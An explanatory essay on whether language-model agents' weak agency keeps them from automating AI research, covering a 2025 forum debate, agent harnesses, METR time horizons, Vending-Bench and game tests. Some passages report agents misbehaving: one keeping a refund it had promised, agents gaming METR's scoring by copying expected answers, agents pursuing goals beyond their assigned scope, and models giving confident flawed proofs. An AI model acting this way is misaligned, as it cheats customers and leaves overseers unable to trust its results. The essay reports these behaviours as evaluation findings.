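# Language models' weakness at agency, and whether they can automate the remaining steps to superintelligence

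## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how the text it is given continues. These models hold an enormous amount of human knowledge, and newer ones work through hard problems in writing before they answer. Companies also run them as agents. A surrounding program gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, carries out the actions the model specifies, and returns each result so the model can choose the next action. In principle, an agent like this could do most of what a person does at a computer.

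Language models have performed much worse as agents than their knowledge would suggest. They lose track of long tasks, repeat actions that have already failed, and start each session having learned nothing from the last. The ability they lack is usually called agency.

The gap matters for paid work and for forecasts about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds both the best humans and large human organisations at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts that put superintelligence only a few years away tend to assume that AI systems will first take over much of AI research and speed it up. An agent that cannot complete a long project seems poorly suited to that.

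### The argument of July 2025

One objection to such forecasts emerged in July 2025 in the comments on *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a long dialogue between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about the dangers of advanced AI takes place. Benson-Tilsen asked how anyone could be confident that general machine intelligence would arrive within a few years. His doubts were about creativity. He argued that a child works out largely alone what a chair is and only later learns the word, whereas a language model mostly copies the concept from human text. He thought general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas, and he saw no strong evidence that anyone has most of them. Demski thought that models were already slightly creative, and that research could accelerate even without much machine creativity, because models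 that take over the laborious parts give human researchers more time to think.

Demski worried that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever machines cannot yet do. One commenter discussed an ability that is easier to check, which is getting things done. He wrote that people can reasonably disagree about whether models know and reason like undergraduates or like graduate students. He saw much less room for disagreement about whether they can get things done, since the models of that summer could not sensibly run a vending machine business. He weakly suspected that serious research depends on the same ability and eventually stops making progress without it.

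Another commenter's explanation was that a model stops learning when its training ends, so it has to work out again in every session what a person would learn once. Without memory or agency, it keeps getting stuck in loops, which makes it useless for the vast majority of jobs. He concluded that if agency does not improve as models grow, language models are much less likely to automate away the remaining bottlenecks to superintelligence. He still expected superintelligence fairly soon, even if language models stall, because computing power on the scale of a human brain is becoming cheap enough for researchers to experiment with other designs. His argument is only about language models, so a person can accept all of it and still expect superintelligence in the 2030s.

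Pulled apart, it has five premises:

1. Language-model agents are weak at agency. They are much worse at carrying a goal through many dependent steps than at answering questions about the same subject.
2. The weakness shows up as loops and drift. In a loop, an agent repeats actions that bring no new information and no progress. In drift, it slides away from the goal or loses hold of something it had already established.
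3. Agents that loop and drift cannot hold most jobs.
4. AI research needs the same ability, so agents too weak for a job are also too weak to clear the remaining bottlenecks by themselves.
5. Scaling up current methods will not supply the ability. (Neither commenter claimed to know this. Both treated it as open, and the conclusion depends on it.)

These premises are less tightly linked than they seem in the prose version. Someone can accept that agents get stuck in loops and still deny that they are useless at work, because an employer can give an agent the short tasks within a job and have a person keep track of the whole. Premise 3 would then be true of whole jobs, but agents could still do a good deal of paid work.

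One participant in the thread challenged premise 4. The vending machine agents failed partly because customers could talk them into bad deals, and the participant doubted that automating AI research requires resistance to such manipulation. The reply was that a researcher needs a closely related ability, to resist bad but convincing ideas, including its own. Demski had described a similar problem. When he asked the models of the time to prove a new theorem, they typically returned a plausible proof containing a basic logical error, and the errors got harder to spot with each new version. He attributed this to training that rewards satisfying the request over admitting doubt. If he is right, better training could remove the fault, and the question then falls under premise 5.

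Premise 1 describes agents at a particular time, so it quickly becomes outdated. The commenter who called agents weak had also bet that the length of task they can complete would level off before eight hours of human work. He conceded after the result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. A narrower version of the doubt behind his bet remains, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) still lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI.

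### How a language model becomes an agent

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces for a given input. Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across a huge body of mostly human writing, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Demski points out that this method is naturally limited by what humans write down in quantity.

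Reinforcement learning raises the ceiling on what a model can learn to do. The model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. In the version behind ChatGPT, released in November 2022, the scores come from a second model trained on human judgements to tell better answers from worse. The model is then limited by people's ability to recognise a good answer, which generally exceeds their ability to write one. The "reasoning models" that followed in September 2024 train on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning, the procedure keeps the chains that end in a correct result, and further training makes the model more likely to reason that way. On Demski's account, models are now limited by what people can test, which may be far beyond what people can do themselves. He also counts on some of the improvement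 carrying over to tasks that nobody can grade so neatly, which make up most of agency in the open world.

When training ends, the company freezes the weights. The model can still pick things up during a conversation, because its input includes everything said so far, but that input has a maximum length, called the context window. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to a form of amnesia, because current systems have one memory in their weights and another in the context window, with no pathway between them. Whatever a model picks up in a conversation is therefore lost when the conversation ends.

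The remaining component is the harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, instructions, limits and any files meant to serve as memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Its example is a small request to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project.

The harness assembles a prompt before the request reaches the model. The prompt contains general instructions and a list of tools, including a shell for running commands on the computer, a tool for updating a plan, and web search. It also specifies the agent's working folder, which folders the agent may write to, and when it must ask permission. The user's request goes at the end.

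The model reads this prompt (observing) and produces either a message for the user or a request to use a tool (choosing). For the diagram, it produces some brief reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness executes the command (acting), appends the printed file to the prompt, and sends the lengthened prompt back to the model. The model can then choose again, with the contents of the README in its input. It might request to look through the code to see what the diagram should show, and at some point it has to request an edit to the file. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool request, in this case a message saying it has added a diagram of the client and server. In Bolin's example, the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the cycle starts again with the entire history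 in the prompt.

This small case helps explain much of what goes wrong with agents. Codex makes each call to the model self-contained, so all continuity between steps lies in the text that the harness sends. If a fact drops out of that text and isn't saved in a file, the agent loses it. The turn ends when the model writes a closing message, whether or not the diagram is any good, so a model that wrongly judges its work finished will still end the turn.

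The prompt also grows with each step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). After 100 steps the prompt is 100,000 tokens long, and because every call repeats everything before it, the harness has sent 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about five million tokens. Codex keeps the old prompt intact at the front of each new one so that the servers can reuse earlier computation. But the whole prompt must still fit in the context window, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the conversation passes a set threshold, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter stand-in. Demski blamed this kind of summarising for some of the loops in a well-known experiment in which Anthropic's Claude played Pokémon. Once the record of earlier attempts was gone, the model had no way to notice that it was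 repeating them.

### Agency, time horizon, bottlenecks

Agency, in this argument, is the ability to pursue a goal through many dependent steps, notice what went wrong, and change course. Suppose a diagram in a README comes out garbled. An agent with some agency opens the page, finds the fault, and tries another way of drawing it. A weak agent with the same tools and harness makes the same edit again, or reports success without checking the page.

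The word "dependent" is important in that definition. One commenter in the thread replied that chess programs beat the best human players in the last century by searching through sequences of moves, and that this is already a frightening kind of agency. The counterargument was that the world has no short list of legal moves and no fixed rules for what follows from each, which is why there are superhuman chess programs but no superhuman autonomous drones. Chess does show that machines can plan many steps ahead. Outside a game, an agent needs a good enough model of its surroundings to plan with, and some way of finding out when the model is wrong.

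A harder problem is telling whether an agent is unable or unwilling to do a task. Some people read agents' failures as failures of alignment, meaning that the model could do the task but its training has not made it pursue the user's goal. The commenter who pressed the point about agency was not convinced. He reasoned that a capable agent with different aims should be visibly competent at something, and the models of 2025 did not appear to be pursuing much of anything. The distinction may hardly matter to an employer, but it matters for a forecast because a model that has the skill and does not use it could improve suddenly with a modest change in training.

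Agents are usually measured by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes. A model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of five-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of one hour and a 50% horizon of five hours. The 80% horizon is shorter because longer tasks are generally harder.

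A horizon therefore means little without its success rate and type of task. As an extreme example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon will reach years or even decades of human work on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability on the same tasks, it expects a horizon closer to hours or days than months.

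Very long horizons may also overstate a model's agency. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* puts the horizon on some software tasks at more than a hundred hours already, and asks whether the measure is still meaningful for tasks that take several weeks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split up because each step depends on the exact state the previous one left behind, but several weeks of work can usually be split into parts that different people could do in parallel. A model might therefore complete a "hundred-hour task" as a series of much shorter ones, which requires less agency than a single continuous task of that length.

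Demski uses "superintelligence" for a system that can do almost anything better than humans can, and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for the fairly general models that already exist. Benson-Tilsen objected strongly to the second usage, because whether current models are generally intelligent at all was a large part of what they were arguing about. A claim that "AGI" is near or has arrived is therefore unclear unless the speaker defines the term.

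The remaining bottlenecks are the unsolved problems and the work only humans can do that stand between current models and superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Reaching it would automate a large part of the human work, but would not settle whether humans or AIs decide which experiments are worth running.

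How much good agency would help depends on what the bottlenecks mostly are, and in their dialogue Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagree about this more sharply than about the models themselves. Demski thinks AI research has suffered from a huge backlog of ideas that nobody had the labor to implement. In his example, a professor's plan for a new kind of architecture can take generations of graduate students thirty years to build. Cheap and competent coding agents would clear that backlog even if they never produced an original idea, so he thinks agency in programming is most of what a rapid acceleration needs. Benson-Tilsen thinks the missing ideas are of a kind most researchers never have in a lifetime, and that ten times the spare time would not yield ten times as many. On his view, good agency would help but would not be enough. Premise 4 therefore matters much more if Demski is right.

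### What "scaling alone" can mean

Premise 5 is the hardest to pin down, because people use "scaling alone" for at least three different things.

The narrowest meaning is larger pretraining, which uses the same recipe with more text, more weights and more computation. Few people now argue that this is enough. Demski, arguing for short timelines, quoted an estimate that the raw computing power of a frontier training system grows about 3.55-fold a year. He thought superintelligence by July 2030 was unlikely if the only change was bigger training runs, even if they were about 568 times bigger by then. He also expected the money for such growth to become scarce sometime between 2028 and 2030.

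A broader meaning covers everything the laboratories already know how to scale up: pretraining, reinforcement learning on many more tasks, and the computation spent on each answer. Much of their current effort goes into this work. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. The essay argues that training on this scale is hard to reconcile with a belief that human-like learners are close, because models that will soon learn on the job as people do have little need to practice Excel beforehand. The laboratories' best reply is that enough specific skills might add up to a general one, which is an empirical question.

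The widest meaning is any progress that keeps the basic design of a language model. It would cover new training methods as large an advance as the two that produced ChatGPT and the reasoning models, which by Demski's count have arrived about once every two years. He treated such advances and scaling as alternative routes to AI research assistants capable of major innovation. One or two more advances that large would produce them, or scaling alone would do so before the money ran out.

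The widest meaning makes premise 5 almost impossible to test, because the answer depends on what people call a system. The commenter who blamed missing memory conceded that a system with lasting memory and learning might not count as a language model. Someone else could find a familiar network inside the same system and count it as a success for scaling. The middle meaning covers more compute, data and training tasks within existing methods, with no new way of learning. The argument should be held to this meaning, because people could observe premise 5 failing under it.

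With that meaning, premise 5 can be true even if the conclusion is false. Continual learning, in which a model makes lasting improvements from experience after it goes into use, would count as a new way of learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution to it in 2026, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with those who consider its absence a major bottleneck. If Douglas's prediction came true and agents became competent as a result, the premise would still be true, because scaling alone would not have supplied agency, but systems built on language models might go on to automate the research.

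## What tests of agency showed in 2025 and show now

The commenter who called agents weak in July 2025 was thinking of a few public tests in which agents ran a real shop, ran a simulated vending machine business, or played the video games Pokémon and NetHack. These tests suited his argument because a lack of specialist knowledge is rarely what makes them hard. Children finish Pokémon, and language models have been trained on many guides to it, so an agent that still gets stuck lacks something other than knowledge.

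### A shop and a simulated vending machine

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shop. The full record of the business would not have fit in the context window, so the harness included a place for the agent to keep notes.

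The shop lost money. The agent was good at finding suppliers for odd requests, but it sold metal cubes below cost and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs about $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. An employee pointed out that a staff discount makes little sense in a shop where nearly every customer is staff. The agent agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts, but was offering them again within days. This last mistake is the closest to what the argument means by weak agency, because the agent had stated the problem and then went on as before.

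Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025, which used newer models and a better harness that included a customer database and an inventory showing what each item had cost. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before it quoted a customer anything. A second agent acting as its manager helped much less. So part of the improvement came from people telling the agent when to check, which a more capable agent would have worked out itself. The agent was still easy to fool. When the *Wall Street Journal* hosted a version of the shop, its reporters talked the agent into giving away stock, and the business ended up with a loss of more than $1,000.

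Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in February 2025, simulates the same job so that many models can attempt it under equal conditions. An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's spot. It has to find suppliers by email, order goods, stock the machine and set prices. None of these steps is hard, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first results, finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, though it sold nothing in its worst run.

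The bad runs tended to start with a small mistake. An agent would assume that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, send its helper to stock the machine, and get an error because the goods were not there yet. A person would wait until the afternoon, but some of the agents concluded that the business had collapsed. One tried to close it, found that the simulation was still charging the daily fee, and wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. Andon Labs found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so forgetting cannot be the whole explanation.

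A harder second version, released in November 2025, covers a full simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 on it that month, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn around $63,000, so the newer agents stay in business but don't run it very well. Opus 4.6, under instructions to maximise its bank balance, also promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. This is a new kind of bad behaviour, because it requires an agent to keep pursuing its goal rather than drop it after one error message. In the 2026 incidents at AI laboratories, agents also persisted toward goals outside their assigned scope.

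### Games, and how much the harness does

Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, could not get its character out of the house where Pokémon begins. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the game's eight badges in Anthropic's tests in February 2025. On the public stream that followed, it spent about three days in one cave, repeatedly walking the same passages. Another participant in the thread objected to Pokémon as evidence because much of the trouble came from poor vision. The model often could not tell from a screenshot where the walls were.

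The objection was a good one. In May 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, using an independent developer's harness that turned the screen into a text map and let the model call helpers to find routes and solve puzzles. The first complete run took around 800 hours and a later one about half that. In August GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in roughly 6,500 steps, where OpenAI's earlier o3 had needed about 18,000. Gemini's run came two months before the thread, so the claim that language models in general could not finish Pokémon was already false. It is hard to say how much credit the models deserve, because a harness that supplies a map spares the model some of the noticing that agency requires.

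NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, and a character who dies stays dead, whereas a beaten Pokémon player returns to the last healing centre and tries again. In the first results of BALROG, a set of games that academic researchers use to test models, the best model averaged about 1.5% progress through NetHack. The researchers also found that models could fail to act on what they knew. For example, a model could answer correctly that eating rotten food is dangerous, then eat it during play and die.

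Old games are weak tests because the training text is full of advice about them. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses small new games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal from the results of its own moves. People can solve all of the games. The best model at release scored 0.5%, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the context window, so better handling of the same model's working memory raised its score by 37 points. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher one matters more for judging what a company could deploy, provided that the harness would also help outside small games.

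### How METR turns tasks into hours

Each of these tests has its own scale, so dollars earned in a simulated vending machine business, such as $8,000, can't be compared with Pokémon badges. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a common unit called the time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced with their colleagues. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In their first results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran a shop that spring, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes.

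METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It picks a harness for the model, tunes it on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, for a total of about a thousand runs. It then fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length.

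In the curve's simplest form, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)^*k*, where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's figures for GPT-5, which were a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The odds are therefore four to one at 25 minutes and even at 137 minutes, which gives a *k* of about 0.8. Doubling the length of a task then divides GPT-5's odds by nearly 1.8, so on the curve GPT-5 should succeed about 36% of the time on a task of four and a half hours.

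On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of success therefore varied widely among tasks of similar length, rather than being about 50% on each. Length is only a rough proxy for difficulty. METR also counts only work that can't be trivially split up, so it would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. The later steps in its long tasks depend on the earlier ones, which is why the measure is relevant to agency.

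### From two hours to the end of the scale

GPT-5's result looked modest at the time. One commenter replying to tdo called the 25-minute figure strong evidence against the AI Futures Project's fast scenario, which projected an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter could not see where an eightfold gain would come from. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, and that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

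The gains arrived a few months behind the fast schedule. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from METR's chart that the same model's 80% horizon is about four hours.

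| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (about 3 h on the later task set) | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | about 1 hour (before a correction) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours |

These rows are not strictly comparable, because METR enlarged its task set in January 2026 and corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates that March. Neither change is nearly large enough to explain the growth from minutes to hours.

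Estimates of how fast the time horizon grows depend on the starting date. Ziegler and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little over threefold growth a year. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the part of 2025 he had seen. Using the enlarged task set, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 89 days for the period since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that release, described the recent pace as roughly tenfold a year. The commentary predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets. More recent estimates of the doubling time are mostly around four months, or eightfold growth a year.

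Two reanalyses from the autumn of 2026 test how reliable the trend is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks turned out to be hardly any harder for the models, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. This easy stretch does not seem to explain the acceleration in the trend, because growth was faster on the harder part of the scale. On Lee's figures, models went from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, doubling about every six months, and then from 40 minutes to 12 hours in the next fourteen months, doubling every three and a half months.

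The other reanalysis concerns the human time for each task, which METR treats as exactly known although some tasks had few attempts and others had no successful one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included that uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the ordinary difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could also distort the doubling time. For now, the estimated pace of improvement is more reliable than any statement that a given model can do "twelve-hour tasks".

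### Why the scale gives out above 16 hours

To measure a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. By 2026, its first collection had few tasks left that models could not do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The January release raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. When a model solves many of the longest tasks, the top end of the curve depends on a few results, and the human times for those tasks are partly estimates.

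METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. Lee reports that David Rein of METR publicly insisted that the estimate is very noisy. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its staff had expected this problem. In an informal poll of about a dozen of them, the average probability was 68% that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. They also thought there was a substantial chance that METR would no longer be reporting a comparable number by then.

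METR estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, has a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating. An agent cheats when it gets the scoring program to register a success without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the expected answer and copying it. Counting such runs as failures gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes gives the highest. The difference is a factor of about 24, or four and a half doublings, which equals about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

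All three numbers are open to objection. An agent that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so scoring the run as a failure may understate its skill. But cheating leaves the work undone, so an employer would hardly accept the 270-hour figure. METR says it has people review suspicious runs before it publishes, which helps catch cheating but doesn't settle how to score it.

METR has responded by building longer and less tidy tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that the new set includes tasks that should take people far longer than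 the old ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially on it. Models did worse where the work calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. One reason is that even the people grading a design may disagree about whether it is any good.

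### Work that is cheap to check, and work that isn't

Agents look strongest at programming, especially when a machine can tell them whether they have succeeded. One example is the July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. A port takes an enormous amount of work, but there is very little doubt about the goal, because the old program already defines what the new one has to do. Running the same tests on both shows where they differ. An agent can make hundreds of mistakes and still finish, because each one causes a failed test that it can act on. Redwood Research's forecast of horizons measured in years by the end of 2026 applied only to this kind of work.

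A fix can pass a project's tests and still not be good enough for its maintainers to accept. SWE-bench gives models real bug reports from public software projects and runs the project's tests on their fixes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that when METR had maintainers of such projects review fixes that had passed, they would have rejected about half, for poor code or for ignoring the project's conventions. The rejected fixes may still have fixed the bug, but maintainers have to work with the code afterwards, and the tests don't measure how easy that is. Some of these faults are also quick to correct once a reviewer has pointed them out, so the result is better evidence of how often agents' first attempts are good enough than of what agents could do with feedback.

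METR has never claimed that its tasks resemble ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* bases its criticism on METR's own list of the differences. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That seems too strong, because a model that fails at a tidy three-hour task will rarely manage an untidy one, so a short horizon on METR's tasks is evidence of weakness. Long horizons, however, need adjusting for these differences before they can be used to judge whether a model could do a job.

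OpenAI and Google have now published figures that allow a rough comparison between benchmark results and real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' actual tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam compares these figures and similar ones from Google with METR's chart. At 80% reliability, he estimates the horizon on real internal work at about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward because some tasks were ambiguous or impossible. The horizons predicted from the models' general benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

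Part of that gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR times people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, and says its estimates probably overstate how long an expert would need. OpenAI's figures are in hours of work by researchers who know their own code. As Naam acknowledges, METR put the difference at up to tenfold, so an hour of the researchers' work could correspond to as many as ten hours on METR's scale. That still leaves a factor of three or four at 80% reliability, which messier tasks may explain. The predicted horizons are also extrapolated, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on an index of general capability. Nobody has tested that rule on the newest models with long enough tasks.

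Anthropic would be the obvious third case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company closely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Even among frontier models, more intelligence does not reliably make an agent more useful. In *AI #197*, Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest frontier model in early December 2026, as smarter than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. He kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. He is one user with his own habits, but benchmark rankings would not have predicted his choice.

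### The sceptic's own test

The commenter had said in the 2025 thread that he would give the short-timelines view a probability of 75% or more if competent agentic behaviour started to appear. Another participant pressed him to define this and suggested an agent that often completes messy software tasks that would each take a skilled person a week, doing plenty of debugging and asking whoever set the task about anything ambiguous. He agreed that this would count, and said that horizons beyond 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would also be enough.

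In December 2025 he posted an update with mixed evidence. The AI Futures Project had forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the middle of that year, and the best model in December was still at about 81%. But OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had managed longer tasks than he expected. He had come to trust the straight line on METR's chart over the short and medium term because it had held, and he thought he might lose his bet that it would level off. He still saw no conflict with his view, since one would also expect smooth growth if agency is hard and improves bit by bit. He added that he often felt confused about language models and held his beliefs rather weakly. Two months later, after the result for Opus 4.6, he conceded the bet.

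The test of realistic work remains unsettled, even though the bet about METR's chart has been conceded. On METR's tasks, the horizon has passed 8 hours and very probably 16. On OpenAI's real tasks, agents working alone still fail nearly two-thirds of the time when the job would take a researcher four to eight hours. Taken at face value, that result puts the 50% horizon at around three hours, well short of 8.

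Whether agents have passed this test also depends on whose hours are counted. If a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours would take a newcomer thirty, the same agents have already passed in METR's units. The commenter did not say whose hours he meant. The description he accepted was of a task that takes "a skilled human" a week, which could mean either. But he insisted on the word "realistic", and a realistic task normally goes to someone who knows the project. On that reading, agents had not met his test by December 2026.

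Between March and October, the odds of success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from about one success for every seven failures to about one for every two. If the odds kept multiplying at that rate, success would become more likely than failure early in 2027, and the same might happen on 8-to-16-hour tasks within months. This extrapolation uses only two data points. Researchers also tend to give their agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. However, Naam finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts imply.

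## How errors build up over a long task

Agents may struggle with long tasks partly because small error rates compound. Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake makes the whole task fail. If the steps are independent, the agent finishes with probability p^n. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time then has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and about a one in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000.

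By the same formula, small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent completes. Setting p^n to one half and solving for n gives ln 0.5 / ln p, the number of steps an agent completes half the time. That is 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 138 at 99.5%. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of the task, so each doubling needs a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. A test of single steps would hardly show the move from 99% to 99.5%, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore give a false impression of slowing progress.

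Both results assume that every mistake is fatal. Suppose the agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but finds and fixes nine out of ten mistakes before they do any harm. Then only one step in a thousand is fatal, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Catching a mistake in time helps as much as avoiding it, which is why the definition of agency includes noticing what went wrong. The formula p^n overstates failure in programming, where failed tests expose many mistakes and an agent can undo most of them. It is more accurate for an agent that sends payments, which are harder to undo.

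### How earlier mistakes affect later ones

The formula also assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't make the next step harder. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the first two words are "table" (17) and "river" (−40), the correct totals are 17 and then −23.

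The first experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion weights, which answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Even the best, the largest Qwen3 model, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors after 15 turns. Larger models went much longer without an error than smaller ones, although the small ones already had enough knowledge for a single step. Accuracy on individual turns also fell during the run, so p was not constant.

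Accuracy could have fallen because the growing text was harder to handle whatever it contained, or because the models' earlier mistakes caused new ones. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length caused part of the fall. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but they too got worse when it contained mistakes.

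Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from pretraining, because after a long record of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a fairly likely continuation. A larger model is better at continuing text, so size alone probably would not help.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the answers in their history were all wrong or all correct. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to simply continue the text and more likely to work towards the right answer. The set-up also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and the researchers noticed that the models did not refer back to their previous answers.

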